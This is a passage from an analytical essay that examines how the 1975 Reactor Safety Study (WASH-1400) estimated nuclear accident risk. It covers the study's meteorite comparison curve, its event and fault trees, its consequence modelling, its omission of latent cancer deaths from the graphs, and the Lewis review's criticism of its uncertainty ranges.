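Being "hit by a meteorite" also suggests a stone striking one person rather than an explosion over a city. *Kinetic Damage from Meteorites*, a NASA conference abstract, mentions only one recorded injury of this kind, an indirect one, and estimates about one death worldwide in several thousand years. With today's population, a person's annual chance of dying this way is less than 1 in 10 trillion. A reader who pictures such a stone will think the Reactor Safety Study claimed reactors were thousands of times safer than it did.

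Partridge also repeats a critic's joke that the report was somewhat more likely to be substantially wrong than its reader was to be hit by a meteorite. The joke works only with the personal version of the comparison, which may help explain why that version lasted.

### Later estimates of impact deaths

Until 2002, scientists generally expected an event like Tunguska every 200 to 300 years. Doug ReVelle of Los Alamos National Laboratory and his colleagues then studied the light and sound of large meteors, partly using recordings from a listening system built to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that such events happen only about once in 1,000 years, SpaceNews reported.

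Blake's arrival rates agree surprisingly well with this. A body carrying the energy of 10 megatons of TNT, roughly that of the Tunguska explosion, would arrive somewhere on Earth once in 700 to 1,400 years, depending on its speed. This range comes from interpolating between the two values that follow from Fliegel and Hulman's letter. So if the 1975 curve is badly wrong, the arrival rates are probably not the reason.

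The number of people an impact would kill is less certain. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published an assessment of the impact hazard in *Nature*. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball called their figures "scary" but noted that there was no authenticated record of a meteorite killing anyone. Their assessment also predates the 2002 result, which lowered the estimated frequency of Tunguska-sized events by a factor of three to five.

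Even with the lower rate, a rough calculation suggests that the 1975 curve is too low at 1,000 deaths. The United States covers about 1.9% of the Earth's surface, so if a Tunguska-sized explosion happens somewhere once in 1,000 years, one should happen over the country about once in 50,000 years. The 1975 value of once in a million years would be right only if one in 20 of those explosions killed 1,000 people or more and objects of other sizes never did. One in 20 seems too few, because the area that Tunguska flattened would hold nearly 70,000 people at average density. If half of the explosions killed that many, the frequency would be once in 100,000 years, ten times the value on the curve.

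The true share depends on where people live, because an average combines empty desert with crowded cities. A science definition team that NASA convened in 2003 accounted for the actual distribution of population. Later researchers simulated many impacts at random locations, also varied the properties of the incoming body, and reported a range of outcomes instead of a single curve.

The explosion of a meteor over Chelyabinsk in Russia on February 15, 2013, was a rare test of the assumptions about damage. It released about 500 kilotons of energy and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly through broken glass, but killed nobody. On Blake's rates, a body of the meteor's mass, around 12,000 tons, should arrive about once a century. Even so, many researchers concluded that they had underestimated the danger. David wrote for SPACE.com that scientists had misjudged how often large airbursts occur,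 and that in computer simulations they did more damage than nuclear explosions of the same energy. The usual models had treated the two as equivalent, but an asteroid's momentum carries the blast towards the ground, while a nuclear bomb is nearly stationary when it explodes.

Mark Boslough of Sandia, the laboratory where Blake had worked, led the team behind such simulations. Sandia Lab News reported that he told documentary makers a Tunguska-sized event directly over a big city could kill hundreds of thousands of people or even a million. *Updated Population and Risk Assessment for Airbursts from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* (Boslough and Brown, 2015) included this extra damage in a new risk analysis. The analysis was based on asteroids not yet discovered, since a tracked asteroid with a known, safe orbit should not be counted as a random impact risk. Better tracking lowers the estimated risk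 most for the largest bodies, which are the easiest to find.

The 1975 meteorite curve looks too low, probably by a factor of about ten at 1,000 deaths, though that factor depends on an assumption about what share of explosions would be deadly. Correcting it would separate the meteorite and reactor curves, which the Executive Summary found to coincide. Reactor risk would then look smaller by comparison, but the correction would not show that the reactor frequencies were right.

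## The reactor curve, calculated from component failures

Rasmussen's team calculated the reactor curve from the failures of ordinary parts such as pumps, valves and diesel generators. They began by asking how a large amount of radioactivity could escape. About 98% of it stays inside the uranium fuel as long as the fuel is cool, so a large release requires the core to melt, which happens at about 5,000°F. This can happen even after the reactor is shut down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 7% of the reactor's previous power. In a large plant, this is more than 200 megawatts of heat, which pumps have to carry away.

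A core can melt in two main ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the emergency cooling fails. In a transient, an event such as a power cut requires the reactor to shut down, and either the shutdown fails or the remaining heat is not removed.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initial failure and splits at each safety system into two branches, one in which the system works and one in which it fails. A broken pipe followed by four systems gives 16 paths. About half of these can be removed as impossible, because none of the other systems can run without electricity. The trees for the Surry plant contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences. After this kind of pruning, roughly 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt remained.

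One of the important accident sequences at Surry begins with a power cut. The figures below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report. The frequency in each row is the previous row's frequency multiplied by the chance of the next failure.

| Event | Chance | Frequency per reactor-year so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 a year | 1 in 5 |
| The backup supply of cooling water fails | 1.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
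| Grid power stays off for more than about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 6 in 1,000,000 |
| Power returns too late to run the containment's safety systems | 0.5 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Pressure bursts the containment building | 0.6 | about 2 in 1,000,000 |

The failure rate of the backup water supply came from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a system and traces back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. The team's introductory example is a loss of electricity to the safety equipment, which needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls. Losing either would disable the equipment, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each is 0.001, the total is 0.002. Alternating current fails only if both the grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. They continue down the tree until every branch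 ends in a part or a human action with a known failure rate.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts is correct only if the failures are independent. If one event can disable several parts, which is called a common-cause failure, the result can be far too low. With grid power available, Surry's backup water supply had a 4 in 100,000 chance of failing when needed. During a power cut, the chance was almost four times as high because some of its pumps then depended on the emergency diesel generators, and the plant's two reactors shared a generator that could serve only one of them.

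The team found another dependence at Surry, where two valves separated the reactor water from emergency cooling pipes built for about a quarter of the water's pressure. If both valves failed, the water would burst those pipes outside the containment. This would disable part of the emergency cooling and let radioactivity bypass the containment. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing, leaving only the other. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at 4 in a million per reactor-year and calculated that monthly tests would reduce it by a factor of about 20.

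### Failure rates and the chance of a core melt

A few hundred reactor-years of nuclear experience were not enough to give failure rates for most parts. The team therefore took much of their data from other industries, including fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. Mistakes by operators and maintenance workers were important in about half the systems, but data on human error were sparse, so those rates depended partly on judgement.

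The range for a single failure rate usually spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000. A computer program repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty for each system. The team could compare its predictions with actual failures for only two systems, and both predictions were within about a factor of two. This is some evidence that the method worked for individual systems, but the comparisons did not test the combinations of failures that melt a core.

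Two failures account for most of the core-melt estimate for Peach Bottom, the other plant. Reactors had about ten shutdowns a year. The team put the chance that heat removal would fail at 1.6 in a million per shutdown, and the chance that the reactor would fail to shut down quickly at 1.2 in a million. Over ten shutdowns, these add up to 28 in a million per reactor-year, close to the published total of 3 in 100,000.

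The total for Surry was 6 in 100,000. Leaks from holes between half an inch and two inches wide contributed the most. They contributed much more than breaks wider than six inches because they were ten times as frequent and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. This finding was important because safety reviews had concentrated on the largest breaks.

Pressurised-water reactors like Surry's were expected to outnumber boiling-water reactors like Peach Bottom's by about two to one by 1980. Weighting the two estimates accordingly gives a core-melt probability of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The team put the upper limit at 3 in 10,000, six times as high, but Lewis and colleagues later judged that the study had greatly understated its error ranges.

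As a check, the team noted that commercial and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, and took this to suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Like the shorter commercial record, this is fairly weak evidence, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a 14% chance of no accident in that time.

### What would escape from a melted core

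Rasmussen's team concluded that most core melts would cause no early deaths, although earlier studies had generally treated a core melt as a public disaster. The outcome depended on how the containment failed. At Surry, the molten fuel would most likely melt through the concrete floor after half a day to a day. The soil would trap most of the radioactivity, and the delay would let some of it decay or settle inside the building.

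Two kinds of failure were much worse. Pressure from steam and burning hydrogen could burst the building, or molten fuel could fall into water and cause a steam explosion strong enough to drive a piece of the reactor vessel through the roof.

The team grouped the sequences into release categories, each with its own timing and amount of radioactivity. Surry had nine categories, seven of them for core melts, and Peach Bottom had five, four of them for core melts. In Surry's most likely core-melt category, 0.002% of the core's iodine would escape, compared with 70% in its second-worst category. The team was unsure of the size of each release, so they moved 10% of each category's probability into the next larger category and 10% into the next smaller one.

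The two designs differed more in how much radioactivity a core melt would release than in how often one would happen. Peach Bottom had a much smaller containment, which gases from the molten fuel would probably burst. By the published figures, at least a tenth of the iodine would escape in about nine out of ten core melts at Peach Bottom, but in only about one in five at Surry. Because Peach Bottom's core would melt half as often, the difference between the two death curves was smaller than their uncertainty.

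The release estimates were based on experiments with small fuel samples. The team thought these experiments overstated the release, because a small sample has more surface for its volume than a whole core. But nobody had confirmed this with a large-scale experiment, so the team did not lower its estimates.

### Weather, population and evacuation

The number of early deaths from a release depends on where the wind carries it and who is there. The team calculated the results for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

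The Reactor Safety Study used a year of hourly weather records from each of six sites chosen to represent the country. The team took 90 starting times, half in the daytime and a quarter in each season, and gave each a probability of 1 in 90. The computer then tracked the plume as wind speed, atmospheric stability and rain changed, but kept its direction fixed. The team considered this pessimistic overall. A sample of 90 could still miss rare weather, which matters most at the high-consequence end of the curve.

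The Reactor Safety Study divided the land around each of the 68 reactor sites into 16 wedges and used census data to count the people in each. It kept the most crowded wedges separate so that averaging would not hide the cases in which wind carried radioactive material toward the most people.

The computer converted the radiation that people received into a chance of death. At a dose of 320 rads to the whole body, 1% of people would die within a year. At 510 rads half would die, and at 750 almost everyone would. A modest change in dose can therefore greatly change the number of deaths.

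Evacuation was therefore important to the calculation. The team assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would leave, at speeds based on past American evacuations, none of them from nuclear accidents. For the largest releases, it assumed one to two hours of warning. The team recommended steps to ensure that plants had the instruments and communications to give such warnings, so the calculation partly relied on arrangements that were not yet assured.

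Multiplying the probabilities of the release, weather and population also assumes that they are independent. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that violent weather might cause an accident, but argued that its turbulence would quickly dilute the radioactivity. That argument is reasonable for a tornado but less convincing for an ice storm, which could cut the power and slow the evacuation without dispersing the plume in the same way.

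### From one in 200 years to one in a million

The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for 100 plants. It expected an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at those plants only once in a million years. Dividing the two rates gives one core melt in 5,000 that would cause that many early deaths. In the table below, the shares for 10 and 100 deaths are the study's own, and the last two rows are calculated by the same division.

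| Early deaths | Chance per reactor-year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 170 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,300 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The largest toll, 3,300, requires the largest release, the worst weather and a wind blowing towards one of the most crowded areas. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the largest release would occur in somewhat less than 10% of core melts, the worst weather occurs less than 10% of the time, and less than 1% of the wedges have the highest population densities. Multiplying these gives a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 per core melt.

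The report has no such breakdown for 1,000 deaths, but its release figures allow a rough one, in which most of the reduction comes from what happens outside the plant. Across the 100 plants, about a third of core melts would release at least a tenth of the iodine. If any of those releases could kill 1,000 people, the containment lowers the probability by a factor of about 3, and weather, population and evacuation must lower it by a further factor of about 1,700. If only the very largest releases could kill that many, the containment accounts for a factor of about 10 and the other three together for about 500.

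In this calculation, evacuation lowers the number of deaths in each combination, so fewer combinations reach 1,000 deaths. It has no probability of its own. If a failed evacuation made every death toll ten times as high, accidents that kill 100 people on the published curve would kill 1,000. Disasters of that size would then be expected once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it shows that an error in the evacuation model could matter as much as a large error in the core-melt estimate.

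### From two reactors to 100

The team chose Surry Unit 1 and Peach Bottom Unit 2 because they were the largest plants of their types about to start operating.

The Reactor Safety Study argued that multiplying the average result for its two plants by 100 would overstate the risk from 100 plants. The two plants were the 24th and 34th large reactors to come into operation, and their designs dated from 1966. Design work on the 100th plant began in 1971, after the AEC had significantly improved its safety requirements. About two-thirds of the 100 plants would be newer than the two in the study, and the safety record of cars and aircraft suggested that newer designs would be safer.

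The argument is plausible for the average plant, but the study's findings show that details can matter a great deal. The shared diesel and the untested valves were features of one plant's design and testing programme. Another plant might have neither problem, or might have a different one that nobody had looked for. Stricter rules help only if builders follow them, and the team found weaknesses in how the designers of the two plants had applied the earthquake requirements. The team still thought it "fairly reasonable" to extend the results to 100 reactors, but recommended studying the differences between plants and repeating the whole assessment in five to ten years.

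### The case for completeness

A calculation like this can include only the accidents that analysts think of. The team admitted that they could not prove they had included every important one, but they gave several reasons for confidence. They had located all the significant radioactive material at a plant. By far the most was in the core, and the storage pool for used fuel held on average less than 5% as much. A large release required the fuel to melt, which can happen only if it produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. Engineers had studied the possible causes of such an imbalance for more than 20 years, and the team had used event trees to screen thousands of accident sequences.

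This reasoning is stronger than a list of accidents because it starts from the physical conditions that any large release must meet. It also means many omissions would have little effect. The team estimated that each reactor vessel would rupture once in 10 million years, and that the rate would have to be about 100 times higher to matter to the overall risk.

A missing sequence could still matter if it bypassed the containment. Failure of Surry's two valves accounted for only about 7% of the plant's core-melt probability, but for half the probability of its second-worst release category. If the team had overlooked this failure, its core-melt estimate would have barely changed, but its estimate of the chance of a very large release would have been much too low.

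In the 1974 draft, the team relied on judgement about large electrical fires and did not calculate their probability. After a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, they added a numerical analysis of such fires, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final study. They estimated that these fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years. This was a fifth of the total from all other causes, and they concluded that it was within the uncertainty of their results. By their own analysis, their earlier judgement had therefore been roughly right. But they based the new figure mainly on one fire and acknowledged that it might not apply widely.

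The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its probabilities because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. The study expected sabotage to cause nothing worse than the largest accident in its calculations.

### Data on the parts, but not on the disaster

The reactor curve was calculated using a great deal of real data, including equipment failures, weather records, census counts and past evacuations. The hurricane curve used counts of actual deaths, which already include the effects of wind, flooding and evacuation, so a mistake about any of those effects cannot distort the count.

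To plot the reactor curve at 1,000 deaths, the team had to estimate how often parts fail, whether the core then melts, how the containment breaks, how much radioactivity escapes, where the wind carries it, how many people leave in time and what dose would be fatal to those who remain. An error in any of these estimates carries through to the published frequency, and in 1975 there was no record of reactor disasters to check it against.

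## Which deaths the reactor curve counted and which it left out

Even if every number in the reactor calculation is right, the reactor curve leaves out latent cancer deaths, which would occur over the 10 to 50 years after an accident. The horizontal axis of Figures 1-1 and 1-2 is nevertheless labelled "Fatalities". The notes under Figure 1-1 mention the omission of car accidents but not of cancers. Readers learn about the cancers only from a footnote on the previous page, where the reason given for leaving them out is the lack of comparable data for other hazards.

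### How many deaths are missing

The team did calculate latent cancer deaths, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report gives as a yearly rate. Most of these deaths would occur over a few decades, so multiplying the rate by 30 years gives a rough total to compare with the early deaths.

| Frequency for 100 plants | Early deaths | Latent cancer deaths per year | Latent cancer deaths over 30 years |
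|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 years | fewer than 10 | 170 | about 5,000 |
| Once in 1,000,000 years | about 1,000 | 860 | about 26,000 |
| Once in 10,000,000 years | 3,300 | 1,500 | about 45,000 |

The two tolls in each row have the same frequency, but they need not come from the same accident. Early deaths require high doses, so they depend on how many people are close to the plant when the plume passes. Latent deaths depend on the sum of everyone's doses, including very small doses to people hundreds of miles away. Wind towards a nearby town could cause many early deaths, while different weather could spread the same release over far more people. The middle row therefore means that accidents causing at least 26,000 latent deaths are about as frequent as accidents causing at least 1,000 early ones, not that one accident would kill 1,000 people at once and 26,000 later.

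The averages differ even more. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accidents at 100 plants would cause about two latent cancer deaths a year, compared with 0.003 early deaths. By the study's estimates, the graphs therefore leave out more than 99% of the expected deaths. Most estimates of the death toll from Chernobyl also consist mainly of latent cancer deaths.

Two deaths a year is still a small number compared with the 160 Americans killed by lightning in 1969. But including latent deaths would greatly change the comparison of large disasters. Accidents with about 5,000 or more latent deaths would happen once in 10,000 years, so accidents with 1,000 or more must be at least that frequent. The published frequency for 1,000 or more deaths is once in a million years, so counting latent cancer deaths would raise it by a factor of at least 100. Air crashes with that many deaths would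 then be at most five times as frequent as reactor accidents, instead of 500 times, and hurricanes at most 400 times, instead of 40,000. Reactor accidents of this size would be at least 100 times as frequent as meteorite impacts, instead of equally frequent.

The Executive Summary compares the 170 cancer deaths a year in the table's first row with the 17,000 normally expected each year among 10 million exposed people, and concludes that the increase would be hard to detect. That is a fair point about detection, but the study applied a much stricter test to other disasters. A hurricane that killed 1,000 people in a region of 10 million would also raise that year's deaths by only about 1%, yet all 1,000 deaths would appear on the graph.

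### Whether other disasters also cause delayed deaths

The footnote's reasoning works only if other disasters cause delayed deaths on a similar scale, which is very unlikely for dam failures. The table's middle row has 26 latent deaths for every early one. At that ratio, the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, which killed 125 people, would have had to kill another 3,250 later. About 4,000 people were in its path, so more than 80% of the survivors would have had to die from its delayed effects. Air crashes are an even clearer case, because almost everyone they kill is on board.

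Hurricanes are harder to judge, because they disrupt housing, incomes and medical care for millions of people. Young and Hsiang (2024), in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, estimated that an average storm leads to 7,000 to 11,000 extra deaths over the following 15 years, while official counts average 24 per storm. Like the predicted number of radiation cancers, the larger figure is a statistical estimate that doesn't identify individual victims. If it is roughly right, the hurricane curve also omits most hurricane deaths.

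Rasmussen's team could not have known this in 1975, and they were right that they lacked comparable data on hurricanes. But they could still have drawn a second reactor curve that included the latent deaths they had calculated, and explained that the other hazards had no such curve. Leaving out the cancer deaths made reactors look safer compared with dams and aircraft, but possibly not compared with hurricanes.

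### Illness and contaminated land

The graphs of deaths also exclude people who would fall ill soon after an accident but recover. The Executive Summary says there would be about ten times as many of them as early deaths. That ratio is roughly right for the worst accident, which would cause 45,000 early illnesses and 3,300 early deaths, but the average ratio is much higher. In the summary's figures for people living near reactors, injury is 67 times as likely as early death.

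The team also expected thyroid nodules, which are small and usually treatable lumps, over the longer term. A once-in-10,000-years accident would cause about 1,400 cases a year, compared with a normal 8,000 in the exposed population. It would also cause about 25 genetic defects a year in later generations.

The worst accident could force people to leave 290 square miles, almost the area of New York City. Over an area about 50 times larger, authorities would have to check milk and other farm products for a month or two until the radioactive iodine decayed. Figure 1-3 includes the cost of these measures, but the graphs of deaths do not show that losing land was much more likely than mass death. For 100 plants, the team expected an accident requiring relocation from 20 square miles about once in 1,000 years, and one causing ten or more early deaths once in 30,000 years.

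### What outside reviewers recalculated

Leaving latent cancer deaths out of the curve would have mattered less if the estimates in the August 1974 draft had been right. In the draft, the worst accident caused 110 latent cancer deaths a year, or about 3,300 over 30 years. Several groups of reviewers concluded that this was far too low.

One of them was a group of a dozen scientists and engineers working for the American Physical Society, chaired by Harold Lewis, who later led the 1977–1978 review. The group published its summary, *Nuclear reactor safety*, in Physics Today in July 1975. It used the same radioactive releases as the draft and the same references on biological effects, but estimated "substantially larger long-term consequences". Much of the difference came from people who would keep living on land that was contaminated, but not enough for the draft's rules to require evacuation.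 The group did not make its own estimates of early deaths or accident probabilities, so its criticism concerned only what would follow a given release.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, commenters on the draft said it might have underestimated latent deaths by a factor of 25 to 50. In response, the team rebuilt its model of accident consequences, and most of the predicted consequences became more severe. The values below are for accidents expected once in a billion reactor-years.

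| Result of the worst accident | 1974 draft | 1975 report | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 2,300 | 3,300 | 1.4 times |
| Early illnesses | 5,600 | 45,000 | 8 times |
| Latent cancer deaths per year | 110 | 1,500 | 14 times |
| Land requiring relocation (square miles) | 30 | 290 | 10 times |
| Land requiring decontamination (square miles) | 400 | 3,200 | 8 times |
| Property damage | $6.2 billion | $14 billion | 2.3 times |

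Radioactive cesium on the ground exposes people for years, though weathering gradually reduces the exposure. The draft used the wrong rate for weathering, and correcting this mistake was the main reason the estimated average number of latent cancer deaths rose about sevenfold.

Two other changes nearly cancelled each other out. Both affected the expected number of cancer deaths per million man-rem. Man-rem measure the total dose to a population, so the total is a million man-rem whether a million people receive 1 rem each or 100,000 people receive 10 rem each. The draft assumed 100 deaths. Calculating the dose to each organ separately raised the number to about 200. The team then assumed that radiation does less harm per unit when people receive it slowly or in small amounts, which brought the number back to about 100.

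That last assumption was more open to dispute than the cesium correction. A National Academy of Sciences report, which the team had used as a reference, assumed that the number of cancers rises in proportion to the dose. The team cited newer data and the advice of its medical consultants to justify departing from this rule, but it did not assume that any dose was completely safe.

The number of cancers also depends on the dose at which people have to move. In the new model, people could stay in a city or suburb if cleaning kept their total dose below 25 rem over 30 years. At 100 deaths per million man-rem, a person who received that dose would have an extra 1 in 400 chance of dying of cancer. A stricter limit would prevent some of these deaths but force more people from their homes. The latent deaths and the relocation area therefore depend partly on a policy choice, and either figure can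 be low because the other is high.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the draft in two stages, in December 1974 and August 1975. It concluded that the team had probably underestimated the health effects of the largest releases, but did not estimate by how much in its published comments. It also found other errors and omissions, but thought the vast majority barely affected the overall risk.

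The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety regulation, and the Sierra Club made a much stronger criticism in a preliminary review in November 1974. They concluded that the draft understated deaths and acute illnesses by a factor of 16, so an accident predicted to kill 2,300 people would kill about 37,000. They also calculated that accidents killing 2,300 people would be 400 times as frequent as the draft implied, because releases that the draft treated as much less deadly would also kill that many.

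The revised model partly supports this criticism. Illnesses in the worst accident rose eightfold, but early deaths rose by only 40%. The team rejected one argument for many more early deaths, that radiation inside the gut would kill people who survived the dose to the rest of their bodies. It estimated that a fatal dose to the gut was about ten times as large as a fatal dose to the whole body. In reactor accidents, the gut and the whole body would usually receive about the same dose, so the whole-body dose would kill first.

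The Union of Concerned Scientists then published *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (Kendall, Hubbard and Minor, 1977), a book-length review of the final report. The group forecast more than 14,000 deaths from nuclear accidents before 2000 if the country built a large number of plants, according to the Harvard Crimson article *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977).

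For comparison, the Reactor Safety Study's average of two latent deaths a year for 100 plants implies about 45 deaths over the same period. Even ten times as many plants would imply only about 450. The forecast's total also depends on how many plants operate and how often they have accidents, so it is not simply a correction to the health estimates.

### The Lewis review's findings on health effects

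In 1978, the Lewis review found that even the revised estimates could be too low. The estimate of early deaths depends heavily on the dose assumed to kill half of the people who receive it. The draft had used 266 rads, and the final report used 510. Lewis and colleagues found that using 340 rads would triple the estimated number of early deaths.

The choice between 340 and 510 depends largely on medical care. The higher value applies to patients who receive supportive treatment, such as antibiotics and blood transfusions, and the lower one to those who receive little treatment. Good care is a reasonable assumption for a few victims, but it is much less certain after the largest accident, when 45,000 people would be ill at about the same time.

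Tripling the deaths would raise the largest early toll from 3,300 to about 10,000. Accidents with 1,000 or more early deaths would happen about once in 300,000 years instead of once in a million. A threefold increase is within the factor of 4 that the study gave as the uncertainty in its death tolls. Reactor accidents would still be far less frequent than most of the other disasters, provided the accident probabilities were right, which the review doubted.

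The possible error in the cancer estimates was larger. Lewis and his colleagues thought the number of cancers could be five times the study's estimate, and at most ten times. The 26,000 latent deaths at a frequency of once in a million years would then become 130,000, or at most 260,000. Such an increase would weaken the Executive Summary's claim that the cancers would be hard to notice. The estimated 860 deaths a year would add about 5% to the normal number of cancer deaths among 10 million people, while five times as many would add about 25%.

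In their review, Lewis and his colleagues also credited the Reactor Safety Study with being the first to calculate thyroid damage, delayed cancers, genetic defects and contaminated land systematically, although it had not displayed these effects prominently. Much of the evidence against the study's graphs therefore comes from its own calculations.

### The dispute over the word "early"

The simplest correction would have been to change the axis label from "Fatalities" to "Early fatalities". Reviewers of the draft repeatedly asked for this, but the team did not change the label. Lewis and colleagues called the lack of response egregious.

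The EPA objected both to leaving latent deaths out of comparisons of fatalities and to comparing them directly with immediate deaths. In its reply, printed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team called this "a troublesome matter" and agreed that the direct comparison would be inaccurate. It defended its use of normal cancer rates as the best available way to put latent deaths in perspective. That may explain why the team did not add the cancers to the curve, but it doesn't explain the label. The team could have added the missing word when it revised the same graphs at the EPA's request to show uncertainty factors.

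There are good reasons not to simply add early and latent deaths together. A person who dies of cancer 30 years after an accident loses fewer years of life than someone of the same age who dies within weeks. Latent deaths are also spread over decades and a very large population, so they would not overwhelm a community as a sudden disaster would. Lewis and his colleagues held that latent deaths should be neither simply added to early deaths nor left out.

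The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later set a separate safety goal for each kind of death. Lochbaum (2000) quotes the goals in *Failing the Grade*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. For people near a nuclear plant, the risk of immediate death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of immediate death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

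## The Lewis review's case that the uncertainty was understated

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the reactor curve's frequencies an uncertainty factor of 5 and its death tolls a factor of 4. Lewis and colleagues examined both and concluded that Rasmussen's team had claimed far too much precision.

### The group and its finding

The review followed a complaint from Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs and held hearings on the study in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to convene a group that included critics to write a new summary. The commissioners declined to replace the summary but agreed to an independent review. They asked the review group to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the comments of outside experts, examine the state of risk assessment and recommend how the NRC should use it.

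Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the seven-member group. Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Frank von Hippel of Princeton had served with him on the American Physical Society's 1975 study. Herbert Kouts had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then the NRC. Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric utilities' research organisation, and William Rowe for the Environmental Protection Agency. Fredrik Zachariasen was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Some members had criticised the Reactor Safety Study, some had defended it and others had not been involved.

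Saul Levine, who had managed the Reactor Safety Study from day to day, helped Lewis draft the group's charter and choose its members. Budnitz became Levine's deputy at the NRC a month before the group finished, and Lewis kept him in the group. These ties make it harder to attribute the group's criticisms to hostility toward the study.

The group reported in September 1978, after a year of work and 12 meetings. It was "unable to determine whether the absolute probabilities of accident sequences" were "high or low", but believed that the error bounds "are, in general, greatly understated". The members wrote that the factor of 5 was too small and that they could not produce a better number in the time available.

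The finding means that the true accident frequencies could be much further from the study's estimates, in either direction, than the study had indicated, so it does not imply that accidents were more likely than estimated.

### Thin data

Some of the study's ranges for failure rates came from only a few recorded failures. Lewis's group accepted that analysts must use whatever data exist, but thought the uncertainty should then be correspondingly large. Analysts also had to judge how well records from other industries predicted a part's performance in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

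The group did not object to expert judgement in principle. It pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet they match the results remarkably well over many races. But engineers had no experience of a nuclear pressure vessel bursting, whereas bettors have seen many races.

Rasmussen's team almost always assumed that failure rates followed a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Some of the data did not fit this shape, but the group thought the resulting error was at most a factor of two or three. That error is small for one part, but the probability of an accident sequence is found by multiplying several failure rates, so three twofold errors in the same direction would make the result wrong by a factor of eight.

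Failure records can also miss mistakes in design or construction. At Surry, the pumps for two safety systems turned out to have less pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer specified. This mistake could affect several pumps at once, and records from correctly installed pumps would not reveal it.

### The control-rod calculation

Failures with a common cause were the hardest to estimate. The study team rarely had data on how often one defect disabled several copies of the same equipment, so they calculated one probability they considered too low and another they considered too high. They then took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product.

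Lewis and colleagues illustrated the problem with control rods, which stop the nuclear chain reaction when they slide into the core. The team wanted the probability that three particular neighbouring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rod fails | From experience | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lower model: the rods fail independently | 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 in a trillion |
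| Upper model: in 1% of cases where one rod fails, all three do | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 1 in a million |
| Geometric mean of the two models | √(1/trillion × 1/million) | 1 in a billion |
| Plain average of the two models | (1/trillion + 1/million) ÷ 2 | 1 in 2 million |

The group rounded the plain average to about one in a million, so the two results differ by a factor of 500 to 1,000 even though both use the same data and the same two models.

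The geometric mean is so low because it depends on the lower model as much as on the upper one. Adding a fourth rod shows this weakness. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The upper model stays at one in a million, because a defect that affects every rod would disable the fourth one too. The geometric mean still falls another hundredfold, to 1 in 100 billion, while the plain average hardly changes.

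The group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower model was so unrealistic that it contained no useful information, and nothing justified treating the true value as midway between the two models on a logarithmic scale. A plain average is arbitrary too. The group would have preferred to give only realistic upper and lower limits and carry both through the rest of the calculation.

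An incident at the Kahl reactor in Germany had already shown how a shared defect could disable a shutdown system. All the new relays in the system had an improperly cured plastic coating that kept them from opening when the current was cut. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a defect would go unnoticed for an average of two weeks. The chance that the system would be out of order when needed was therefore about 6 in 100,000.

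That is four to five times the study's estimate for the shutdown system, a much smaller difference than in the example of the three rods. Failed shutdowns contributed about 12 of the 28 core melts per million reactor-years calculated for Peach Bottom. Multiplying that 12 by 4.5 would raise the total to about 70, or 2.5 times the original, so this mistake alone would not push the core-melt estimate outside the stated factor of 5.

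### Errors that the final range left out

In principle, the team carried the uncertainty of each part through to the final result. But the group found that the team had used the geometric mean to replace a millionfold range for the control rods with a single number. It also found that the final range omitted some of the uncertainty about how the containment would fail and how radiation would affect people.

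The factor of 4 on deaths had similar gaps. Most of the early deaths occurred in cases where people left only after the radioactive cloud had arrived, which the team assumed would happen a third of the time. The group thought this might be typical, which would roughly triple the early deaths. Its range for the fatal radiation dose could double the number. Together, these two changes would multiply the deaths by about six, which is more than the factor of 4.

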